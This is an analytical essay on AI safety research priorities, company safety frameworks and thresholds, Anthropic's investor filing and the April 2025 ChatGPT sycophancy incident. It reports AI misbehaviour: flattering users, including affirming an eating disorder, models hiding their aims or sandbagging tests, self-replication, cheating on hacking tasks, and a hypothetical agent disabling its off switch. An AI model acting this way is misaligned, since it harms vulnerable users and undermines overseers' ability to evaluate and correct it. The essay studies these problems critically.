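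The field also changed between the two studies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh stopped searching in November 2023, just before the steepest growth. More than half of the 2020 safety papers that Silva and Oduro counted were about understanding how models work. By 2025, about 60% were about attacking, testing or restraining them. Work on the abstract theory of rational agents, the tradition of Omohundro and MIRI, fell from 18% to less than 1%. The 2020 percentages come from only 34 papers.

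### Culture, cost and the missing studies of people

These changes in timing fit several explanations. With ChatGPT, released in late 2022, and the models that followed, researchers had powerful systems they could attack and retrain, which made many safety problems more tractable. The same models made the danger seem more serious. New government funding and new recruits arrived at about the same time. Because all these causes appeared within two years, yearly paper counts cannot separate their effects.

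Safety and ethics researchers publish at many of the same conferences and face similar costs when they recruit volunteers. Yet ethics papers were nearly ten times as likely as safety papers to include a study of people, so cost alone is a poor explanation for the difference. Some of it comes from the subject matter, since examining a model's internal workings doesn't require volunteers. A fairer test would compare papers from both communities on the same question, such as whether a chatbot's advice leaves people worse off.

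*Studying People to Study AI* (2026), by Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers about why they do not study people, and interviewed 17 of them. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 4 (large effect), respondents rated lack of time as an obstacle at 2.6 on average, lack of funding at 2.3, and preferring not to do such research at 1.3. One interviewee had to abandon a study that would have cost $300,000, and another estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

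Training and status also mattered. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about how to study people at 1.9, about twice the rating from researchers who combine technical and social methods. When both groups were asked about the same four risks, the technical researchers saw less advantage in human studies. One doctoral student whose adviser cared only about benchmarks and AGI planned to fit other interests into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research. A woman working on theory avoided studies of people because she feared colleagues would dismiss such research as women's work.

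The survey suggests that the time and resources human studies require are the larger obstacle, and that culture adds to it. But Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together, so the technical researchers who took part were probably more open to human studies than most. Respondents may also have found it easier to blame a lack of time than to admit looking down on a method. Culture also affects the time and resources a study requires, because a computational paper can use benchmarks other people have shared, while someone who wants to study patients may have to start by persuading a hospital to cooperate.

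Counting papers doesn't show how many a danger deserves. Twenty-eight would be far too few if scheming machines were close and more research would help, but might be plenty if such machines were impossible. Without a separate estimate of how serious and tractable a danger was, a low count is equally consistent with neglect, sensible priorities and the difficulty of the problem.

Counts of published papers also leave out grant applications that funders rejected, projects that advisers discouraged and drafts that company lawyers stopped. Records of those decisions would be much better evidence of how developer culture affects which problems get studied, but funders, universities and companies seldom publish them.

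## 2023 to 2026: which dangers AI companies write into their safety frameworks

Most large AI developers publish a list of the dangers they take most seriously in a *safety framework*, a policy covering which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish their own frameworks.

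When a company lists a danger in its safety framework, it promises to look for it and, in some cases, to hold back a product. It may also study other dangers, but it hasn't promised to act on what it finds.

### How OpenAI's Astra crossed a threshold

A framework has four parts: a named danger, a capability threshold, a test and a required response. The *capability threshold* is the level of skill at which the company thinks a model becomes dangerous enough to need the response. OpenAI's model Astra went through all four in the summer of 2026.

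OpenAI had set two thresholds for the danger of cyberattack, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical if, given suitable tools and access, it needs no step-by-step human help to discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack through them.

In early August, a few days of internal tests showed large advances in Astra's coding and cybersecurity skills. OpenAI concluded in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out a Critical rating. After more tests, OpenAI rated Astra Critical on 1 September, the first time it had given any model that rating.

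OpenAI's rules require stronger safeguards before the release of a High model. For a Critical model, they require them during development as well. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring that resulted from the test at about 20%.

But OpenAI had written the threshold, run the tests and judged the results itself, and by 18 August it was also rewriting the framework. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is changing its rules because it learned something from a security breach, as it should, or to make room for a product. There was also a dispute about who did the judging. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) noted in an update that OpenAI said the team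 still existed.

### Anthropic's four thresholds

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds:

- *Known chemical or biological weapons*: a model could significantly help someone with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage.
- *New chemical or biological weapons*: a model could replace one of the few hundred specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to design a weapon as deadly as COVID-19 or worse.
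- *Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings*: people rely on a system so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- *Automated research*: models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or automation could plausibly have doubled the pace of AI progress.

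Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one, and the gains from those years multiply. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At twice the pace, one year would bring a gain of 9 × 9 = 81 times, rather than 18. Anthropic revised this threshold in July 2026 and admitted that it was hard to define in a way anyone could check.

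The threshold covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now Anthropic tests only for AI research. One reason it gives is that AI research is "more tractable to assess than capabilities in other domains".

Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do. Under its original policy, it would pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of risk (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). In February 2026, the company separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI companies closely, objected that many people had made important decisions based on the old promises (*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

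Anthropic still commits to delay in some cases. If it has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It concedes that it often won't have enough information to know whether these conditions are met.

### Which dangers the frameworks cover

Five well-known developers have set thresholds or limits for similar dangers. In this comparison, loss of control includes AI that speeds up AI development.

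| Company and date of framework | Chemical or biological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Removed | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI, August 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

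OpenAI gets "partly" because it set thresholds for AI that improves itself but put several related dangers in a category for further research. According to The Decoder, these include autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself and keeps running without permission, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

A company with a "no" for a danger may still address it elsewhere. Anthropic deals with other harms through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and it covers cyberattacks in a separate document written for California's AI law. But those harms are outside the policy it uses to decide whether it can safely train and release its most powerful models.

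Silva and Oduro found that two companies do include discrimination. NVIDIA, which sells chips and also publishes models, lists "unlawful discrimination at scale" and sends such cases to an independent ethics committee. Cohere, which sells models to businesses, covers harm in ordinary use, including discriminatory results. Its customers probably help explain this. A bank that buys a model to screen loan applicants can face a lawsuit if it discriminates, so it will want to know whether the seller has checked for discrimination.

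### Why most of the lists are so alike

The people who write and test against these frameworks often know one another. Several people who shaped the frameworks had earlier co-written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", including Anthropic's co-founders Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. Paul Christiano, who also co-wrote the paper, left OpenAI to start a research centre whose testing team became METR. METR examined early models from both OpenAI and Anthropic and helped develop the idea of a responsible scaling policy. Companies adopt thresholds for which somebody already has a test, so using the same evaluators can easily lead them to list the same dangers.

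If this explanation is right, companies with different people should list different dangers. NVIDIA, Cohere and Meta all fit this pattern. Meta's chief AI scientist for many years was Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of the idea that AI would escape human control. Meta's first framework, in February 2025, covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta added loss of control in April 2026, after LeCun had left and the company had recruited heavily from its rivals.

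But California's law had also taken effect that January, and it requires large developers to address loss of control. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The causes it covers include weapons, cyberattacks and a model evading its developer. The law, developer culture or both could therefore explain Meta's change.

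Law cannot explain why the first frameworks were alike, because the companies wrote them before legislators acted. GovAI reports that laws in California, New York and the European Union built on the frameworks. Once governments had adopted the companies' categories, the categories became harder for any one company to change, and newcomers had a legal reason to copy them. Silva and Oduro object that the companies developed the categories internally, without consulting the communities that AI might harm.

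The dangers are also serious. Astra's rating is strong evidence of this for cyberattacks. Anthropic said in October 2026 that its most capable models had shown abilities that could meaningfully help someone develop chemical or biological weapons. It also said that its models hacked three organizations on their own during tests, according to a headline in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Someone with no connection to the safety community could reasonably put these dangers first.

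Severity explains less about what the companies left out, because they decided what would count as severe. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Software that denies care to sick patients in many hospitals could reach the first figure over several years. But it would do so one patient at a time, and OpenAI also requires that a danger be sudden or impossible to reverse. Such a definition can fit a real emergency well and still exclude a slow disaster of the same size. Karin Kuhlemann noticed suddenness and irreversibility in "sexy" risks.

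### OpenAI's decision about persuasion

OpenAI's first framework, issued as a trial version in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk: persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The worry about persuasion was that a model might become good enough at changing people's minds to swing elections or run huge campaigns of deception. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the trial version in April 2025, no longer listed persuasion as a tracked category.

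OpenAI had decided to track a danger only if it was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The company said persuasion did not meet these conditions. It would address persuasion through its rules against political manipulation, its investigations of people who misused its products, and its support for labelling AI-made content. It argued that many of the remaining problems needed solutions from society as a whole.

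That argument is reasonable, within limits. Propaganda works slowly and alongside many other influences, so a company would struggle to say when its model had become catastrophic. A release test is poorly suited to such a danger, and monitoring how customers use the model may work better.

However, OpenAI had been able to measure persuasion. In 2024 it compared political articles by GPT-4o with articles by people. The model's articles were not more persuasive overall, but they were in three of 12 comparisons, and OpenAI rated the risk as medium. It rated the same model as low in the other three categories. At the time, OpenAI refused to release any model rated above medium, so the category it removed was the one in which GPT-4o had come closest to the limit. There is no evidence that this was the motive. Still, persuasiveness helps to sell a tutor or a marketing assistant, while skill with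 nerve agents has much less commercial use.

Fortune (2025) reported that several experts praised OpenAI for clearer categories and more attention to models that evade safeguards, while others, including the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, were concerned. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz complained that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risks. Later that month, OpenAI released the flattering version of ChatGPT.

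Regulation brought manipulation back into companies' safety frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for advanced AI, published in July 2025, lists it as one of four risks that developers must assess. Google DeepMind added it to its framework two months later. In May 2026, OpenAI included a section on harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to show how its practices fit the European code and California's law. OpenAI (2026) stressed that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach.

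Manipulation is unlikely to have become much more severe or easier to test in those 13 months. OpenAI's two documents list different dangers mainly because the company chose one list and governments chose the other. This difference is better evidence for a social explanation than the similarity between companies' lists, which could also be due to the dangers' severity.

### Truthfulness at xAI and downloads at Meta

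Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of understanding the universe. He argued that a machine devoted to the truth would be safe because it would find people too interesting to destroy. The company's August 2025 framework turns part of this belief into a test. It treats lying as a sign that people could lose control of a model, and measures lying with MASK, a set of questions used to compare a model's answers under pressure with its answers without pressure. xAI's standard requires a model to lie less than half the time.

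That is a lenient limit for a company that puts truth first. The reasoning behind it also has a gap, because honesty would help people notice a problem but would not make an AI system accept correction. The agent in the earlier example that disables its off switch to finish a task could announce its plan honestly and still carry it out.

xAI probably chose MASK partly because of its founder's philosophy and partly because the test was available and one of the company's advisers knew it well. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, directs the Center for AI Safety, which helped create MASK.

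Meta's early framework reflected a different business, since the company had for years released *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. A company that keeps its model on its own computers can watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can do neither, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. An open-weight developer therefore has a reason to set the strictest limits on misuse.

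Meta instead asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe by giving attackers something they could not get elsewhere. It promised to stop developing a model that did, and not to release one that gave attackers significant help towards a catastrophe. This standard makes sense for a single decision, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already available, but it works badly over a series of decisions. If each of ten releases raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point compared with the best model already available, no release looks important, but the total increase is ten points.

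Companies with closed models can use the same reasoning. Anthropic allows itself to argue that its models add little to the risk that competitors already create. But if that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and an outside trust must approve the risk report, and the company has promised to say when the total risk is high.

Open-weight developers can also test for the worst case. Before OpenAI released an open-weight model in August 2025, its researchers retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They found that it still did not reach the company's High threshold.

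### The same story from two rival companies

The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also written about the future they hope for. Sam Altman's essay "The Intelligence Age" and Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" appeared within weeks of each other in late 2024. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared them using Jasanoff and Kim's concept of a sociotechnical imaginary. Altman's essay has about 1,000 words and reads like a prophecy, while Amodei's has about 10,000 and reads more like a scientist's estimate. Barkett found the same four moves in both:

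- *Self-exemption*: the writer distances himself from hype and then makes enormous predictions. Amodei objected to AI leaders who sound like prophets, but went on to foresee the defeat of most diseases and a doubled human lifespan.
- *Teleological naturalization*: the writer presents advanced AI as the next stage of history. Altman placed an Intelligence Age after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and reduced decades of disputed research to "deep learning worked".
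- *Qualified acknowledgment*: the writer admits a danger but does not let it change the conclusion. Altman mentioned job losses, then observed that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- *Implicit indispensability*: the writer describes a future that people can reach only through companies like his, without mentioning revenue, investors or competitors.

Barkett argues that the two companies, as competitors, have good reason to sound different, so their similarity must come partly from the position they share. Both need the public to accept that private companies should direct a technology that affects everyone.

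Two essays cannot establish that. Barkett had no comparison group, such as essays by university scientists or by the heads of companies outside AI, who may write about progress in the same way. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may be part of the cause, and offers no evidence about whether readers believed either essay. The match is also loose. In the passage that Barkett gives as Altman's self-exemption, Altman concedes that AI will bring serious problems but does not disown prophecy, so the passage would fit just as well under qualified acknowledgment.

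Even so, the second move, treating advanced AI as certain to arrive, helps explain the frameworks. If the technology is coming regardless, the sensible response to a danger is to build it with better safeguards, and not building it hardly comes up. Anthropic's argument about careful developers who pause alone depends on the expectation that advanced AI will arrive anyway. Its promise to delay when it has a clear lead is an exception, and is more concrete than anything Barkett found in the essays.

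### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) counted 93 pages of risks in the 335-page filing. The rocket and AI company SpaceX had 38 pages of risks in a filing of more than 250 pages.

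The S-1 and the safety policy both cover the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, misaligned systems, and AI that takes over research. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the filing's warning that Anthropic's models increasingly do the company's research, "including our safety research", so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it. Models have also become better at hiding their aims, and Anthropic expects that its ability to measure their alignment may decline.

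But the S-1 covers much more, including cyberattacks, misinformation, job losses, surveillance by authoritarian governments, and the concentration of wealth and power. It also lists risks that threaten only the company, such as a shortage of computing power or the loss of a big customer. Incentives explain much of the difference. Shareholders can sue over a risk that a company failed to mention, so its lawyers have good reason to mention everything. But each danger that Anthropic adds to its safety policy commits it to more assessments and possibly to a delay.

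Anthropic's policy and its S-1 filing treat automated research in nearly opposite ways. The policy treats it as a danger, with a threshold that calls for extraordinary security. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that AI which improves its successors is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. Anthropic announced in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met its threshold for this kind of acceleration, because of what it expected from future models.

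Mowshowitz also complains that the S-1 plays down the risk of extinction. Its main sentence on the subject, quoted by ABC News, begins "Concerns have been raised both within our organization" and goes on to mention others, but it doesn't name anyone who holds these concerns. Amodei, the chief executive, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. Investors could find the danger in the filing, but they would not have learned from that sentence that he thought it so likely.

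In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains instead that the S-1 counts harm to other people only when it might cost Anthropic money. The filing mentions excessive reliance on AI once and never mentions *deskilling*, the loss of abilities that people no longer practise. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a second statement about risks to the public, and offers examples from a register of 103 AI harms that he compiled with Oxfam. They include a doctor in Poland who became less skilled after relying on an algorithm, and a worker in Kenya who labelled disturbing text.

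A prospectus's legal purpose is to address investors, so it is unfair to blame it for doing that. Several of Chakravorti's examples also did not involve Anthropic's products. His point about deskilling is stronger, because the safety policy does not set a threshold for it either. Anthropic depends on people to check its models' work, and they could lose that skill without any single incident that would appear in either document.

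### Leaving or staying

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, while the company was preparing to sell shares. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes the charge that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had defended the early theorists in McLean's interviews, wrote the best-known reply from inside the company. He said Coxon was correct. The State of AI reported that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. But he considered current models low-risk, and he stayed at the company. Amodei published his essay on a shared slowdown a few days later.

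By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". According to Digital Market Reports, OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. On 8 October, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning, published an appeal titled "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies".

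The argument for leaving is that concerned employees who stay give the company their skills and credibility. Anthropic appeals to business customers by emphasizing safety, and Hubinger's presence makes that more believable, whatever he thinks of the danger. A resignation can also reach people who would never see an internal memo. Semafor wrote that fears of extinction "broke containment" that week.

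One argument for worried employees to stay at AI companies is the access they have there. Anthropic shares its full risk reports with at least 200 employees, lets staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These protections work only if some of those employees are worried enough to use them. Researchers' beliefs also seem to affect what companies study, as the work on model organisms suggested. If the most worried people leave, those who remain may well include fewer dangers when they write the next list.

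The strength of each case depends on how much influence an employee has. Someone who can delay a release gives up a great deal of influence by leaving, unlike a junior researcher whose work mainly makes a product more useful. Resignations also attract less news coverage as they become more common.

Amodei and the colleagues who had earlier left OpenAI with him wrote the first safety framework, but they also created a competitor, and other companies now cite its progress as a reason not to slow down.

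## April 2025: why OpenAI's release tests missed a flattering ChatGPT

Researchers had described *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare, years before OpenAI had to withdraw an update to ChatGPT because of it in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) traces the warning to 2021, when a researcher wrote about "sycophant models" that pursue human approval above everything else. Anthropic developed a test for the problem in 2022. In a simple test of this kind, researchers ask a model the same question on behalf of users with different opinions and count how often the answer changes to suit them.

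Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times*, found that the company had faced a related problem in 2020, when Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, used its language model. Many Replika users fell in love with their chatbots. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She thought letting Replika use the model was risky, but some colleagues argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together. Krueger later said that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

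In 2024 OpenAI's safety researchers and a team at MIT studied how ChatGPT affected people's emotional well-being. They surveyed more than 4,000 users and asked 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use did not necessarily harm them, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But the finding gave OpenAI a reason to be careful about treating frequent use as a sign of success. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, acknowledges that the company's research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of its release process.

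### How users' approval became part of the reward

The April update was for GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. To make such an update, OpenAI's engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. In April the engineers added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

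An example with invented numbers shows what this can do. Suppose someone asks whether to put their savings into a doubtful business. The main reward signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6. Users' approval is 0.5 for the candid answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. The total reward depends on how much approval counts:

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
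| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 20% | 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74 | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher than the candid one once approval counts for more than a third of the reward. If two changes each added 20 percentage points to approval's weight, engineers who tested them separately would see the candid answer score higher both times, and would discover the problem only after combining the changes.

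OpenAI thinks something similar happened. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler finding, that OpenAI's teams had given too much weight to the exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible if user feedback was the largest of several causes.

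Approval stood in for helpfulness, much as cost stood in for illness in the hospital program. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", written by safety researchers, some of them at OpenAI, had described badly chosen objectives nine years earlier, so the general mechanism was familiar.

### What each check could detect

In its *offline tests*, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts to measure its mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy.

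The safety tests, which could block a launch, mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do something harmful, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. For its most advanced models, OpenAI checked for the dangers in its safety framework, such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a release. The April update came from a handful of versions that had scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. A sycophantic model could still do well on such safety tests, because a flattered user isn't trying to misuse the model and may be delighted with the answer.

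In an *A/B test*, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and compares their behaviour with that of users who have the old one. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and usage patterns. One version, which employees called HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

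The A/B test could confirm that people liked HH, but this was weak evidence that HH was good for them. The engineers had trained the update partly on users' approval, so it was likely to do well on a test that measured approval. Average ratings are also a poor way to detect rare harms. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 typical users would include about seven such people, too few to change the average much whatever happened to them.

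OpenAI's own experts also talked to the model, in what the company called *vibe checks*. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH felt off because it was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. These testers could notice a problem that nobody had thought to measure, but they had no score to report, and their concerns did not automatically block a release.

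### Why the usage figures won

OpenAI said it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good test results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because the people who had tried it responded well, and later called this "the wrong call".

In early 2023 OpenAI hired an audience measurement company to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, had joined OpenAI in 2022 after working at Dropbox and Instacart. He recalled that the tracking was controversial because some colleagues cared more about impressive research demonstrations and did not see why usage mattered. OpenAI then hired thousands of people, many from technology companies that try to keep users looking at a screen. By April 2025 the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of an update's success.

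Whether users come back is a reasonable measure up to a point, since people do return to a useful product, but they may also return because it flatters them. OpenAI's managers had figures for approval but only an impression of sycophancy, much as the Air Force planners had a number for blast damage and none for fire. The testers had to persuade managers who were used to deciding by numbers.

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained that ChatGPT called them geniuses, and when one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report of a more worrying exchange, in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them. On Sunday night OpenAI changed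 the standing instructions it gave the model, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. In its first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Unforeseen, unmeasured or outweighed?

OpenAI already knew that a chatbot might flatter people. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, discouraged it. The company had more reason to be surprised by how much the flattery mattered. OpenAI said that people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more often than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

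OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. In March 2025, Sam Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into the messages, but OpenAI did not see how common such conversations were.

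The two accounts disagree about what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the testers discussed it among themselves but gave vaguer formal feedback. The employees spoke after the update had failed, so they may also have remembered their doubts as clearer than they were. Still, they are less likely to have misremembered a dedicated channel than the strength of an opinion, and OpenAI had a reason to make the warning sound vague.

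OpenAI did not measure sycophancy before the release, though it could have. Anthropic had built a test three years earlier, and OpenAI published sycophancy scores for its next major model that August. Measuring whether months of agreement left someone worse off would have been harder, and companies seldom publish that kind of research on deployed systems. But a test for obvious flattery might have been enough to stop HH. Even with a test, a company may not solve the problem. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that fully fixing it would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

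OpenAI's response to the complaints is the best evidence that it let other goals outweigh the problem. It replaced HH with GG, a version from late March, and said that GG gave more balanced responses. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The company adjusted GPT-4o's instructions to reduce the flattery, but it knowingly kept a model that still had the problem.

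Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it cannot explain crises that occurred throughout the spring and summer. The cases show why the choice to keep GG mattered, although they do not establish that ChatGPT caused each crisis.

The record therefore supports a combination of the last two explanations. OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy, which made it easier to give approval and usage figures more weight than the testers' warning. Neither account shows that managers knowingly accepted harm to vulnerable people in return for growth. The managers seem to have taken users' enthusiasm as evidence of a better product.

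In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica suggests a further cultural reason. She wonders whether people at OpenAI preferred to think of their models as superintelligent agents and did not want to acknowledge that many people used them for emotional support. This is a guess about motives, and she concedes that changes in tone are harder to foresee than the effects of dangerous information. But her guess fits the design of the safety tests, which focused more on attackers and catastrophes than on satisfied users who were being harmed. The product team counted it as a success when those users came back, so both groups could miss sycophancy even though they had very different ideas of failure.

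### Whether the new checks worked

After the incident, OpenAI promised to treat bad behaviour, including deception and personality problems, as a reason to block a launch. It said it would do this based on imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, even if A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model early.

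The first results showed less sycophancy. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), GPT-4o scored 0.145 on an offline test of sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-5's standard model scored 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040. In early A/B tests, the standard model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This was a sensible way to reduce flattery, but it made a good score less independent evidence than it appeared, because a model may learn to avoid the kinds of flattery that a scoring system detects and keep subtler ones. Outside testing gives some reassurance. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that GPT-5 detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed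 over a long conversation.

In October 2025 OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health. The Decoder reported that replies about emotional dependence followed the company's rules 97% of the time, up from 50%. The same month, Turley told employees that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals still included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

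OpenAI was still working on the problem in 2026. In March, according to TechRound, it updated GPT-5.3 to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as hints that tempt people to ask for more. This differs from flattery, but it can also prolong a conversation without helping anyone. Later that year, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant four weeks after releasing it. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead who listed sycophancy among the things the new version improved.

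A release in August 2026 was a better test of the promise to block launches. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that in long simulated conversations with difficult users, 9.9% of the updated GPT-5.6 Sol's replies broke the rules on self-harm, compared with 3.3% for the model it replaced. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model anyway, because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable replies. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

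This decision was more defensible than the one in April 2025. The online experiments had checked for harmful replies, whereas the earlier A/B test had mainly measured whether people were pleased. The simulated conversations were also deliberately harder than ordinary use. But OpenAI had promised that good A/B results would not automatically override other warnings, and in this case it still launched despite a quantified warning. No separate sycophancy test appears in the report's contents, although OpenAI may run one without publishing it.

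OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra, the next major model, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It also describes a new test of whether models cheat on very hard hacking tasks. OpenAI developed this test after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In both cases, a visible failure led OpenAI to add a test for something its researchers already had reason to worry about.

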